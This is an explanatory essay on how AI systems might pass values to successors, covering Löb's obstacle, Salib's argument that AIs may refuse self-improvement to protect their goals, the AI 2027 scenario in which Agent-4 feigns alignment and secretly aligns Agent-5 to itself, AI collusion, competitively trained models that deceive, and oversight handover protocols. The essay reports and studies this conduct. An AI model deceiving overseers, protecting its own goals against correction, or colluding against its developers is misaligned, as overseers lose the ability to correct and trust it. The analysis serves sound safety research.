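An agent could be that careful by changing itself only when it can prove that the change is good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Alignment researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

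Imagine that an AI called A runs a chemical plant. It opens a valve only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that opening the valve is safe. A wants to hand the job over to B, a faster AI with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve B, A has to prove that any valve B opens will be safe to open, which seems to take two steps:

1. B opens a valve only if the axioms prove that opening it is safe. A can establish this by reading B's code.
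2. If the axioms prove that opening a valve is safe, then opening it is safe.

The second step needs an argument, even though it looks obvious, because A relies on the axioms every time it opens a valve itself. In those cases A has the actual proof. When B acts, A knows only that B will have found some proof, so A needs a general guarantee that whatever the axioms prove is true.

Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee. Let S be any statement, and let □S be the statement that the axioms prove S. For any axioms strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, the theorem is:

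If the axioms prove "□S → S", then the axioms prove S.

A can therefore take the second step for a particular valve only if the axioms already prove that it is safe. To approve B, A would have to take that step for every valve, including those neither AI has examined. The axioms would then prove that every valve is safe to open, even one that would blow up the plant, so their proofs could not be trusted.

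The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if the axioms prove L, then S". Suppose the axioms prove □S → S.

1. If the axioms proved L, they would also prove that they had proved it, and from those two facts they would prove S. The axioms can follow this reasoning, so they prove □L → □S.
2. Combining this with □S → S, they prove □L → S.
3. But □L → S is exactly what L asserts, so the axioms have now proved L.
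4. They can therefore also prove □L, and with step 2 they prove S.

A could get around the obstacle by using stronger axioms than B. If A's axioms include the statement that everything B's axioms prove is true, A can approve B. But with this method, B can approve only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, even though each generation is meant to be more capable than the last. If A starts with three of these extra layers of trust, the lineage can approve only three successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but regarded them as only a partial solution.

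### Trusting a mind that one can't predict

A can't check B by working out everything B will do, either. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Fallenstein and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI alignment), calls this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A therefore has to reason about B in more abstract terms.

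People have relied on machines whose actions they couldn't predict. The encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they were willing to run it because they understood how it searched through possible games and could see that the search was aimed at winning. They had also specified what counted as winning, and anyone could check the result. But an AI that trains a neural network as its successor may not know what the network is searching for, or how to tell afterwards whether the result was good.

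The standard model of a rational agent, an ideal maximizer of expected utility, is little help here. Such an agent works out the consequences of each option before choosing, so it would have to know what its successor would do before deciding whether to build it. Fallenstein and Soares instead reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs, because a proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them. They considered this the best model available in 2015, but thought it unlikely that real AIs would base their behavior entirely on proofs.

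A could also avoid the problem by reasoning with probabilities. It could be 99.9% confident that the axioms are right about valves without claiming that they must be. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

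Many researchers doubt that any of this applies to trained neural networks, which don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. People don't either, yet they trust surgeons and pilots because of their training and track records. The self-improving systems that Pu and colleagues survey repeatedly find a weakness, propose a change, evaluate it and adopt it if it passes. An AI that builds its successor this way would never encounter Löb's theorem.

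This objection seems right about current AI, so the Löbian obstacle probably won't stop anybody from building a successor. But tests may not give enough confidence for a very long lineage. If an AI rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, those goals have about a 37% chance of surviving. Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and the result covers only the conditions tested. An AI that improved itself in a dozen large steps would need much less certainty about each one, though each step would change more.

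### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Most accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, takes this view and adds that the AI wouldn't necessarily change itself in ways people would like.

The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that if alignment is hard, a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand, and his argument requires only that the AI act as if it had such motives.

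Suppose an AI that makes paper clips, AI1, considers building a better one, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own objective, and that objective counts only the clips each AI makes itself, AI2 will compete with AI1 for steel and be the stronger competitor. AI1 could avoid this by having both AIs serve a single shared objective, so that a clip made by either counts for both.

Even then, AI1 might not want what the objective rewards. Training rewarded it for making paper clips, which it did by bending metal, so it might have come to value bending metal. AI2 might discover that casting clips in molds is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then do better on the objective, but it would be a disaster for AI1 because it would use up metal that AI1 wants to bend.

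Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have seen it in simple systems. Salib cites an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It learned in a world with more chests than keys, so picking up every key made sense. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including the useless ones.

AI1 can't solve the problem by copying its real goals into AI2, because those goals are spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret. Finding them would require an understanding of neural networks that people also lack. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

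Whether an AI would hold back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the risk of doing so, and to align the improved version.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low |
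| Improve, recognize the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses to work on alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves without a pause | High |

Salib thinks that recognizing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, since anyone who can solve alignment must already understand what could go wrong. He predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", because AIs at that level could recognize the risk but not yet solve alignment.

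AIs in 2026 already help build their successors, even though they can explain the risks of misaligned AI. Recognizing the risk is therefore not enough to make an AI refuse to help. It would also have to care more about a goal of its own than about doing its assigned work, and today's models may have no such goal. Salib's prediction could still come true for AIs that do have such a goal.

An AI could also improve itself without changing its goals, such as by running the same weights on faster chips. Salib replies that this could require the AI to build a semiconductor factory, which people might notice, and that an AI running many times faster might develop different priorities. But an AI can rent or steal chips without building a factory, and it isn't clear why speed alone would change its goals much. Salib's argument is more convincing about new rounds of training than about faster hardware.

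An AI might instead edit itself a little at a time and undo any edit that went wrong. In a shorter version of his paper, Salib points out that an AI whose goals had changed would no longer want to undo the change. It would have to detect the change just before it happened, or let an unmodified copy of itself or someone else decide whether to undo it.

### Pressure from rivals and developers

An AI that would rather not build a successor might still build one because a rival is doing so. Suppose the AI thinks a successor has a probability q of sharing its goals, and that it has a probability s of getting what it wants without one. If failure is equally bad either way, it should build the successor when q is greater than s. If q is 30% and nobody else is building anything better, s might be 60%, and the AI should wait. If a rival is about to build a much stronger system, s might fall to 10%,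 and the AI should build the successor despite a 70% chance that it won't share the AI's goals. Every AI could be in this position, although all of them would be better off if none built a successor.

Salib expects AIs to escape such traps more easily than people do, because of findings about how programs can cooperate. Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor, can help here. Suppose two AIs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "hold back if I can prove that the other will hold back". Both will hold back if they have enough time to search for a proof. To see why, let S be the statement that both hold back. If there is a proof of S, each AI will find it and hold back, so □S → S. Both AIs can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem the axioms prove S, and each AI will find that proof.

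That works for short programs with readable rules. Two trained networks can't read each other's intentions from their weights, so they would have to rely on promises, monitoring or reputation, as people do. Their agreement would also be collusion if their owners wanted them to go ahead.

An AI's developer would probably want a successor even if the AI were wary of building one. Developers compete to release better models, and the AI's reasons for caution don't apply to them. If the AI declined to help, its developer could retrain it, give the job to another model, or have people do it. A misaligned AI that expects a successor to arrive anyway has a reason to help build it, because helping gives it some influence over the result. It also has a strong reason to work first on making the successor share its goals.

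### Agent-4 and Agent-5

*AI 2027* describes a misaligned AI in this position. Agent-4 belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and each copy of it does AI research better than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part was meant to teach honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ends up valuing success and progress in AI. OpenBrain has a written description of how its models should behave, called the Spec, and Agent-4 treats the rules in it as a nuisance to work around.

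In the scenario "AI 2027", an AI called Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because its developer, OpenBrain, will trust it to design the next system, Agent-5, as long as it appears aligned. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, but Agent-4 intends to align Agent-5 to Agent-4 instead.

An older model and OpenBrain's safety team find signs that something is wrong with Agent-4, and the team asks to suspend it. A Chinese rival is two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 continues more cautiously.

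Agent-4 now has to align its own successor, and it faces the difficulty that Salib describes. Its aims are a jumble of conflicting habits and drives, so it has no simple goal to copy, and it can't tell which of its preferences are its real ones. It puts off that question by building Agent-5 with a single goal, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

This is a plausible answer to part of Salib's argument, because an AI that only needs a loyal successor doesn't have to decode all of its own values. It still has to train one goal reliably into a system more capable than itself, and that goal could misgeneralize like any other. People might similarly want an aligned AI to create a successor that protects their ability to decide later, although what an aligned AI should pass on is a separate question.

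The story depends on several assumptions, each of which could be wrong:

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| Training gives Agent-4 lasting aims of its own, and its copies pursue them together | Copies might care only about the task in front of them, or disagree with one another |
| Agent-4 learns to align a successor before people do | It starts with the same poor understanding of AI goals as people have |
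| Overseers can't see what Agent-4 is building into Agent-5 | They did detect signs of trouble in Agent-4 itself |
| The people in charge keep using Agent-4 despite those signs | The vote was close, and a longer lead over the rival might have changed it |

The case for the second assumption rests mostly on how much thinking Agent-4 can do. OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of it, each thinking 60 times as fast as a human, which is equivalent in thinking time to 18 million people. The other side has about ten human alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3, whose conclusions the researchers can't fully trust. But in the same story, Agent-4's copies speed up AI research by only about 50 times, because experiments need scarce computing power. If aligning a successor also takes many experiments, Agent-4's advantage at that task is much smaller than its advantage in thinking time.

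AI 2027 says it is very plausible that people would never catch an AI like Agent-4, but unclear how much lying or sabotage such an AI would need to get its own goals into a successor. It might need very little, in which case there would be little to detect.

They also list the difficulty of aligning a successor among the reasons a misaligned AI might try to escape after all. This makes Salib's conclusion less comforting, because an AI that can't align its successor or stop its developer from building one has only a limited time to act before something more capable replaces it.

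### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document from January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. According to the document, when Claude helps develop other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. It shouldn't steer them toward its own views about what training should aim for, or toward preserving its own traits. If Claude evaluates other models, including its copies and successors, it should show them no special leniency. It should also keep the models it helps build understandable to people.

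These rules concern what Claude does on purpose. They can't prevent a trait from passing through the hidden channel in distillation.

If one of Claude's goals is to defer to people on how to train AI, it can follow the rule against protecting its own traits and still protect its goals, as a realistic agent has been found to do. It would then want its successors to defer as well, which would help keep later generations correctable, as Christiano hopes would happen among corrigible AIs. But if Claude had other goals and treated the rules only as a constraint on them, it would be in the same position as Agent-4, which OpenBrain had also trained to follow a written Spec.

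## Whether competition decides which values survive

Even if an AI passes its goals on perfectly, those goals could become rare if AIs with other goals grow faster. Competition has long shaped values. Animals that care for their young often leave more descendants than those that don't, and societies that prized conquest often took land from those that didn't.

Competition would stop selecting among values if an agent's values no longer affected how much power it and its successors gain. That could happen if a single AI outgrew all its rivals and kept its goals. It could also happen if many AIs with different goals each learned to build successors with exactly its own goals, since the division of power among them would then stay roughly fixed. If AIs can't copy their goals that well, chance and competition will keep changing which values have power. Competition could also leave people with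 little power without changing any AI's values, as in gradual disempowerment, but this debate is about what the AIs themselves end up pursuing.

Competition may continue to affect which values survive, because agents with some values gain more resources than others. A patient agent with different values can copy whatever works and use the resources it gains to pursue its own values later. But it then has to ensure that its successors still share those values, which takes resources that agents that don't care what their successors value can use elsewhere.

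### A race with nothing left over

In a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help their owners spread.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case of such a race. Colonists spread from star to star by launching "seeds", and the first seed to reach an empty star gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights over it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony acts on its own, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

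If a colony launches N seeds and only one in A survives the trip, it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were above 1 at the front of the wave, some colonists could trade growth for speed, for instance by launching fewer seeds sooner. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until N/A falls to 1, when each colony at the front founds one new colony on average and has no growth left to trade.

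Colonists who set resources aside for art or comfort would fall behind. Those in front must have preferences that lead them to race as fast as anyone can sustain, whether or not they enjoy racing.

The result depends on the colonies acting independently. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' goals and strategies will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they coordinate little on larger scales, so selection strongly shapes behavior. A world government or a treaty among AGIs could change that, though competition might continue under either, between departments or between copies of an AI seeking the same budget.

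### Racing now and spending later

Hanson's colonists face the most pressure at the front, but most of the colonized space eventually lies far behind it, so patient colonists can pursue their other values there later. For example, a civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can keep up with one that wants only to expand. It can send out probes that expand as fast as possible and start building good lives only when no empty space remains within reach.

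An instruction to follow particular values would add almost nothing to a space probe that already carries star maps, factory designs and an AI. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling 10 billion light-years. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. Even that delay would eventually be decisive in an endless race, but the race ends because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

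An AI on Earth that wanted to help people could use the same approach. It could do research, earn money and buy chips exactly as a power-seeking rival would, and later use what it gained to help them.

Christiano named and defined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is power, such as money or computing resources, that its holder can later use for any purpose.

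The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because both players can make the same kinds of moves, but an aligned AI and an unaligned one may differ in what they can do or are willing to do.

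In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai points out that gaining as much influence as a rival doesn't guarantee a good outcome, for instance if it matters how soon one acts. He also objects that people may care less about the distant future than some AIs do. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage for the AIs, but Dai replies that even that could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

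A one-time loss can be large. Suppose people own 90% of the world's resources, invest a tenth of them for the long run and spend the rest, while unaligned AIs own the other 10% and invest all of it. If both groups' investments grow equally fast, people will own 47% of the total from then on. If people then spend nine-tenths of their holdings a second time, their share drops to 8%.

Dai's main objection is that a corrigible AI, which follows its user's wishes, may also follow the user's mistakes, and that a user who can't understand a complicated strategy may never let the AI copy it. Christiano replies that the user's wish can be broad, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it. Dai answers that Christiano's earlier proposals involved much narrower wishes, like scheduling an appointment. An AI that sticks to narrow wishes is easier to trust but less competitive.

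Christiano answers that he means what people would want on reflection, and that the AI that people use would learn from an even smarter AI, so human ability wouldn't limit it. This would make the AI more competitive, but people would have to trust the smarter system that taught it. An AI competing at full strength needs freedom to act in ways its user can't follow, and a misaligned AI would abuse that freedom.

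Christiano himself worries that people won't use the winning strategy even if it exists. For example, someone might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea. Patience also doesn't help an agent whose values restrict how it may compete. An AI that refuses to lie can't copy a rival's lies, even if it can copy the rival's factories and research.

### The price of a faithful successor

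Competing for resources now and spending them later works only if whoever spends them still has the original values. A person who saves for a charity over forty years has to worry only about their own values changing, while an AI that builds ten successors has to preserve its values in ten new designs. Agents that will accept any powerful successor can skip that work.

An agent is autopoietic, or self-producing, if its actions increase the number and influence of agents similar to it, whatever it wants. An AI that wanted only paper clips would be autopoietic if making them led to more AIs like itself. The most autopoietic agents will eventually control the future, almost by definition.

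But successors can resemble an agent more or less closely, and insisting on a close resemblance has drawbacks. An agent that accepts a looser resemblance can try risky designs sooner and make many copies without worrying about their loyalty. Similarly, countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies became powerful and spread the parent country's language and customs much farther than it could have alone.

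The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Two lineages of AIs start with equal resources. The careless one doubles its resources every generation. The careful one checks its successors thoroughly, which keeps its values intact but reduces its growth factor by 10%, from 2 to 1.8. After ten generations, the careless lineage has grown 1,024-fold and the careful one about 357-fold, so the careful lineage holds about 26% of the total.

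In the careless lineage, each successor has an 80% chance of keeping its predecessor's values, and those that lose them never get them back. If the lineage has many branches, AIs with its original values will control about 8% of all resources after ten generations. AIs with drifted values, which neither lineage started with, will control 66%.

An AI that wants its values to survive should therefore run the checks, which leave it with 26% rather than 8%. This holds whenever the loss from checking, here 10%, is smaller than the risk of drift it removes, here 20%. Even if the careful lineage does this, most of the world still ends up under values that nobody chose.

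Drift may also cost the careless lineage something. AIs with new values might fight their relatives, break agreements with them or steal from them. Suppose that whenever a successor's values change, the lineage loses part of the resources passing to that successor. After ten generations, the shares would be:

| Resources lost when values change | Careful lineage | Careless lineage, original values | Drifted values |
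|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| A quarter | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Half | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| All | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The lineages tie when half is lost, because a 20% risk of losing half is an average loss of 10%, the same as the checks use up. A lineage whose members must cooperate closely would probably lose a lot when one of them changed sides. A lineage that spreads into empty territory, with each branch looking after itself, would lose much less.

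### Why some drift may be worth accepting

Perfect checking is probably not the best choice even for an AI that cares only about its original values. The last few errors are usually the most expensive to find. Suppose that allowing a drift rate of d per generation costs 0.001/d of the growth factor, so that each halving of the drift doubles the cost of checking:

| Drift allowed per generation | Cost of checking | Resources under the original values after ten generations, compared with free and perfect checks |
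|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 32% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% |

The original values do best with a drift rate of about 3%. Stricter checking keeps a lineage's values purer but slows its growth too much, and the faster growth from looser checking does not make up for the additional loss of values. If selection favored total resources regardless of values, it would favor even less checking.

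The best amount of checking would depend on circumstances. When there are unclaimed resources, such as empty land or a promising new kind of AI, moving quickly brings large gains. New designs are also harder to check, since an AI's experience with the old ones may not apply. Once everything has an owner, most growth means a loss for someone else, and keeping what one has becomes relatively more important. This reasoning is speculative, but it suggests that values would be least stable when AI capabilities were changing fastest.

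### How long the pressure lasts

In the example without losses from drift, the careful lineage's share depends heavily on how many generations the race lasts:

| Generations | Careful lineage's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

*Space races* makes a similar point in reply to Hanson. His colonists travel short distances between settlements, so they go through many generations and selection can have a large effect. Longer journeys would mean few generations, but colonists who made them wouldn't be aiming for the greatest possible speed, and competition among colonists might lead them to other strategies.

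People who doubt that competition will shape AI values expect that a lineage may go through only a few generations before it can copy its values reliably, because an AI able to design a smarter successor is already very good at AI design. Checking would also take few resources compared with what a successor could gain. If the careful lineage gave up the 10% only once, its share would stay at 47%. If it gave up 10% for the first successor and then half as much for each successor as for the one before, its share would level off at about 45%.

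However, checking may continue to take a lot of time and resources because the AIs being checked improve too. A superintelligence could probably align a mind of human ability in minutes, but aligning another superintelligence might take it much longer. Salib describes the problem of an AI that can't read its goals from its own weights. Such an AI would need better tools, and these might not keep pace with new kinds of networks.

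Evidence from current models is mixed, since greater capability helped the overseers more in some of Engels and colleagues' games and their opponents more in others. The most important disagreement in the debate seems to be whether the share of growth lost to checking falls toward zero or stays constant. If it falls quickly, a lineage that takes time to check its successors loses little, but otherwise even small losses add up.

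Carelessness also persists only if successors inherit it. If an AI doesn't control what its successors value, some of them may care a great deal about passing on their values faithfully, and those will tend to have successors that care about it too. Suppose all AIs start careless, 5% of careless AIs' successors in each generation become careful, and careful ones never revert. Even with a 10% penalty on growth, careful AIs' share of resources rises to half and stays there. If 10% or more become careful each generation, careful AIs eventually hold nearly all resources.

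This would slow or stop the drift but would not restore the original values. Each careful AI would preserve the values it happened to have when it became careful, so a period of carelessness could lock in values that nobody had chosen.

### Freezing values in place

The case for lasting stability is that AGI could remove most of what has made values unstable in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several past causes, including foreign intervention, aging and death, and technological or social changes that favor new values. For example, a king may want his policies to last forever, but he dies, and his heirs may want different ones.

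Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, far into the future. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They would need to preserve the information, carry out the intentions behind it, and prevent anyone from disrupting the arrangement.

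Preserving the information seems to be the easiest part of passing on values. If an AI keeps three copies of a file, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. The AI can compare the copies regularly and correct any differences. Animals pass on their genes less reliably than this, and people pass on their beliefs far less reliably.

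Copying a file perfectly is enough to preserve an AI's goals if they are kept in a separate part that stays the same while the rest of the AI improves. Today's neural networks have no such part. An institution could still keep an exact copy of the original AI as a fixed reference and have it judge every successor. But the original would be judging AIs more capable than itself and applying its values to situations it had never encountered.

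An institution without rivals can spend a tenth of its growth on stability and keep its position. If it has rivals, it may be able to preserve its values perfectly and still lose ground to those that don't spend growth on stability. Finnveden and colleagues' claim that AGI makes lock-in feasible is therefore compatible with a long period of competition before anyone is secure enough to lock anything in.

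Some historical evidence supports the view that keeping values stable is a competitive disadvantage. The governments that tried hardest to control what their subjects said and believed haven't become the most powerful, perhaps because they also suppressed useful ideas. But those governments couldn't read minds or copy loyal officials, and an AGI might be able to do something close to both. A group of AGIs with most of the world's weapons and computing power could also agree to stop anyone whose values drifted too far, so that none of them would fall behind by being careful. Such an agreement would be hardest to enforce among colonies light-years apart.

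If competition continues, there is less reason to hope that an AI could compete at full strength through any number of redesigns and then hand what it gained to people. To do that, it would have to keep its values extremely stable, and it might lose to rivals that don't have to. There is also less reason to fear that a fanatical AI could impose an arbitrary goal on the universe forever, because it would need the same stability. But the AIs that win instead might be no better for people, since values that drift don't necessarily become kind.

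People could still influence the outcome. Agents compete largely with other agents, so there may be several stable mixtures of values, and the starting point may help decide which one a lineage reaches. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years, and they still have many traits inherited from before then.

### What customers and voters reward

Selection could affect AI long before anyone colonizes space or AIs choose their own successors. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, including AIs. He expected competition among companies and militaries to favor AIs that take over people's jobs, deceive others and gain power. Selfish AIs might also last longer than ones that make sacrifices for people. He suggested designing AIs' motivations carefully,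 restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

At present, developers and customers do most of the selecting among AIs, so the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves because they wanted friendly dogs, and companies want AIs that follow instructions. But customers can only select for traits they notice. If persuasive lies sell better than the truth and customers can't tell the difference, their choices favor AIs that lie, even though no customer wants one.

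El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win. The models competed in simulated environments for customers, votes or attention on social media, and training made them more successful. Misaligned behavior increased as well:

| Setting | Competitive gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
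| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. A developer that relies on such an instruction while rewarding sales may therefore get a model that sells more but also lies more. The problem comes from what the training rewards, so it could arise even if no developer cut its safety work.

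The percentages are relative increases, so a 188.6% rise in disinformation could mean going from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%. Populist rhetoric is not clearly misaligned, since a candidate may sincerely believe it. Deception and success rose together, but some of the gain in success may have come from better writing, which an honest model could also have learned.

If an honest AI had to give up the whole gain, its disadvantage could grow over time. Suppose two sellers start with equal market shares, and the dishonest one grows 6.3% more in every round because it reinvests what it earns. After ten rounds, the honest seller has 35% of the market. The experiment doesn't show that such an advantage would persist, and real customers who discover a lie may leave, complain to regulators or warn others.

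The experiment supports only one part of the argument about AGIs. It shows that competition can reward behavior people don't want, and that training can strengthen such behavior in a model. It doesn't show that the models acquired lasting values, which they would need before they could deliberately pass them on. The models also didn't build successors, so the results give no evidence about whether careless lineages outgrow careful ones. A closer test would have each model help train the next over many rounds, require some lineages to spend resources on checking their successors, and let audiences remember which models had lied to them.

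## Schemes for an aligned AI to pass alignment on, and the case for putting them first

A developer that checks its successors carefully falls less far behind careless rivals if the checking takes few resources and works well. The leading plan for this is to have each trusted AI help people align the next one. Anyone following this plan must first decide what the next AI should inherit.

### What the next AI should inherit

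An aligned AI could pass on its own values, the specification that its makers wrote, or a readiness to accept correction from people. Suppose the makers of an AI doctor want it to be truthful with patients. Each choice is vulnerable to a different kind of early mistake:

| What the AI passes on | An early mistake | Effect in later generations | Who can still repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own values | The AI cares slightly too much about reassuring patients | Successors share the error and regard it as correct | Only the AIs, unless they let people retrain them |
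| Its makers' specification | The document tells the AI never to alarm a patient | Every system that follows the document withholds bad news | The makers, if new systems follow the latest version |
| Readiness to accept correction | The AI treats an overseer's satisfaction as approval | Successors learn to please overseers instead of informing them | People, until the systems become good at misleading them |

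If an AI with good values passes them on, later systems would keep acting on those values even when a careless or malicious person gave the orders. But an agent that protects its values would protect wrong ones just as firmly, so people would have to get the values right the first time.

People can read a specification, which they can't do with values spread across billions of weights. But the words still need interpretation. If each system learns what "alarm" means from its predecessor's grades, the interpretation can drift while the text stays the same.

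Readiness to accept correction is probably the best target for the first few handovers, because it lets people repair mistakes in the other two. The AI doctor might still be too reassuring, but it would report the fault if it noticed it, and people could retrain it. But this gives a lot of power to whoever does the correcting, and they have to understand what they are correcting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve.

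Developers can also combine these targets. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes AIs that follow a written specification. One rule in it would require them to stay correctable by some group of people or by an institution that people run. The AIs would do the technical work, and people would decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth.

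### A procedure for the handover

Suppose that people have good reason to trust a model, A, and want to build a more capable one, B. The main scheme goes roughly like this:

1. People fix a reference that neither model can change. It includes the specification, test cases that people have judged, and records of how older models behaved.
2. A proposes ways to align B, tries them on smaller models, and writes down each method before seeing its results.
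3. People choose a method and train B with it, on computers that have no access to the internet.
4. A tests and audits B. It looks for situations in which B behaves badly, reads B's reasoning, and uses tests that played no part in B's training.
5. People check a random sample of A's findings against the reference, along with anything A flags as doubtful.
6. If B passes, it takes over some of the work while A monitors it. If it fails, the process returns to step 2.
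7. Once B has earned enough trust, it takes A's place.

The reference gives the lineage the fixed point it needs to keep errors from building up. But people will be able to check only a little of the work against it. Suppose they check 300 of A's findings. If 1 finding in 100 is wrong, there is a 95% chance that those 300 include at least one error. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 26%, and if 1 in 10,000 is wrong, it is 3%. People may also fail to recognize the errors they check. If they recognize only a third of them, then at the 1-in-100 rate their chance of finding at least one is 63%.

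People can also test A by planting faults. They could secretly train a version of B to overstate its success and see whether A notices. This measures how well A catches the kinds of faults people thought to plant, which may be easier to catch than faults they didn't think of.

### From a research plan to safety cases

In 2022, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a minimal product for alignment, meaning an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning better ones. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories*, an outsider's reading of the company's early ideas, describes the intended system as a language model that pursues no goals and is useful only for alignment research. The agents that do research in 2026 are much less limited than the system it describes.

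In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a "superalignment" team that would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a huge scale. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year goal. The plan included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether the team's methods would detect them. The team also ran the experiments in which a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

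The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) how people could tell whether such an AI's research was good. He is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. AIs could do a huge amount of this work, and the results could help people safely automate the rest. For instance, experiments might show when a model that is honest about easy questions stays honest about hard ones. People could use this to judge how far to trust the model's arguments about questions that no experiment can settle. Carlsmith thinks the approach has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways.

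Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs when they are only slightly more capable than the minimum at which deferring could work. Deferring means letting AIs do virtually all of the work of building their successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, which means to pursue a hidden goal covertly and strategically. They could also be fast enough already. A smarter AI might do the remaining work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but that would save little time if people had already spent months making sure it was safe to defer.

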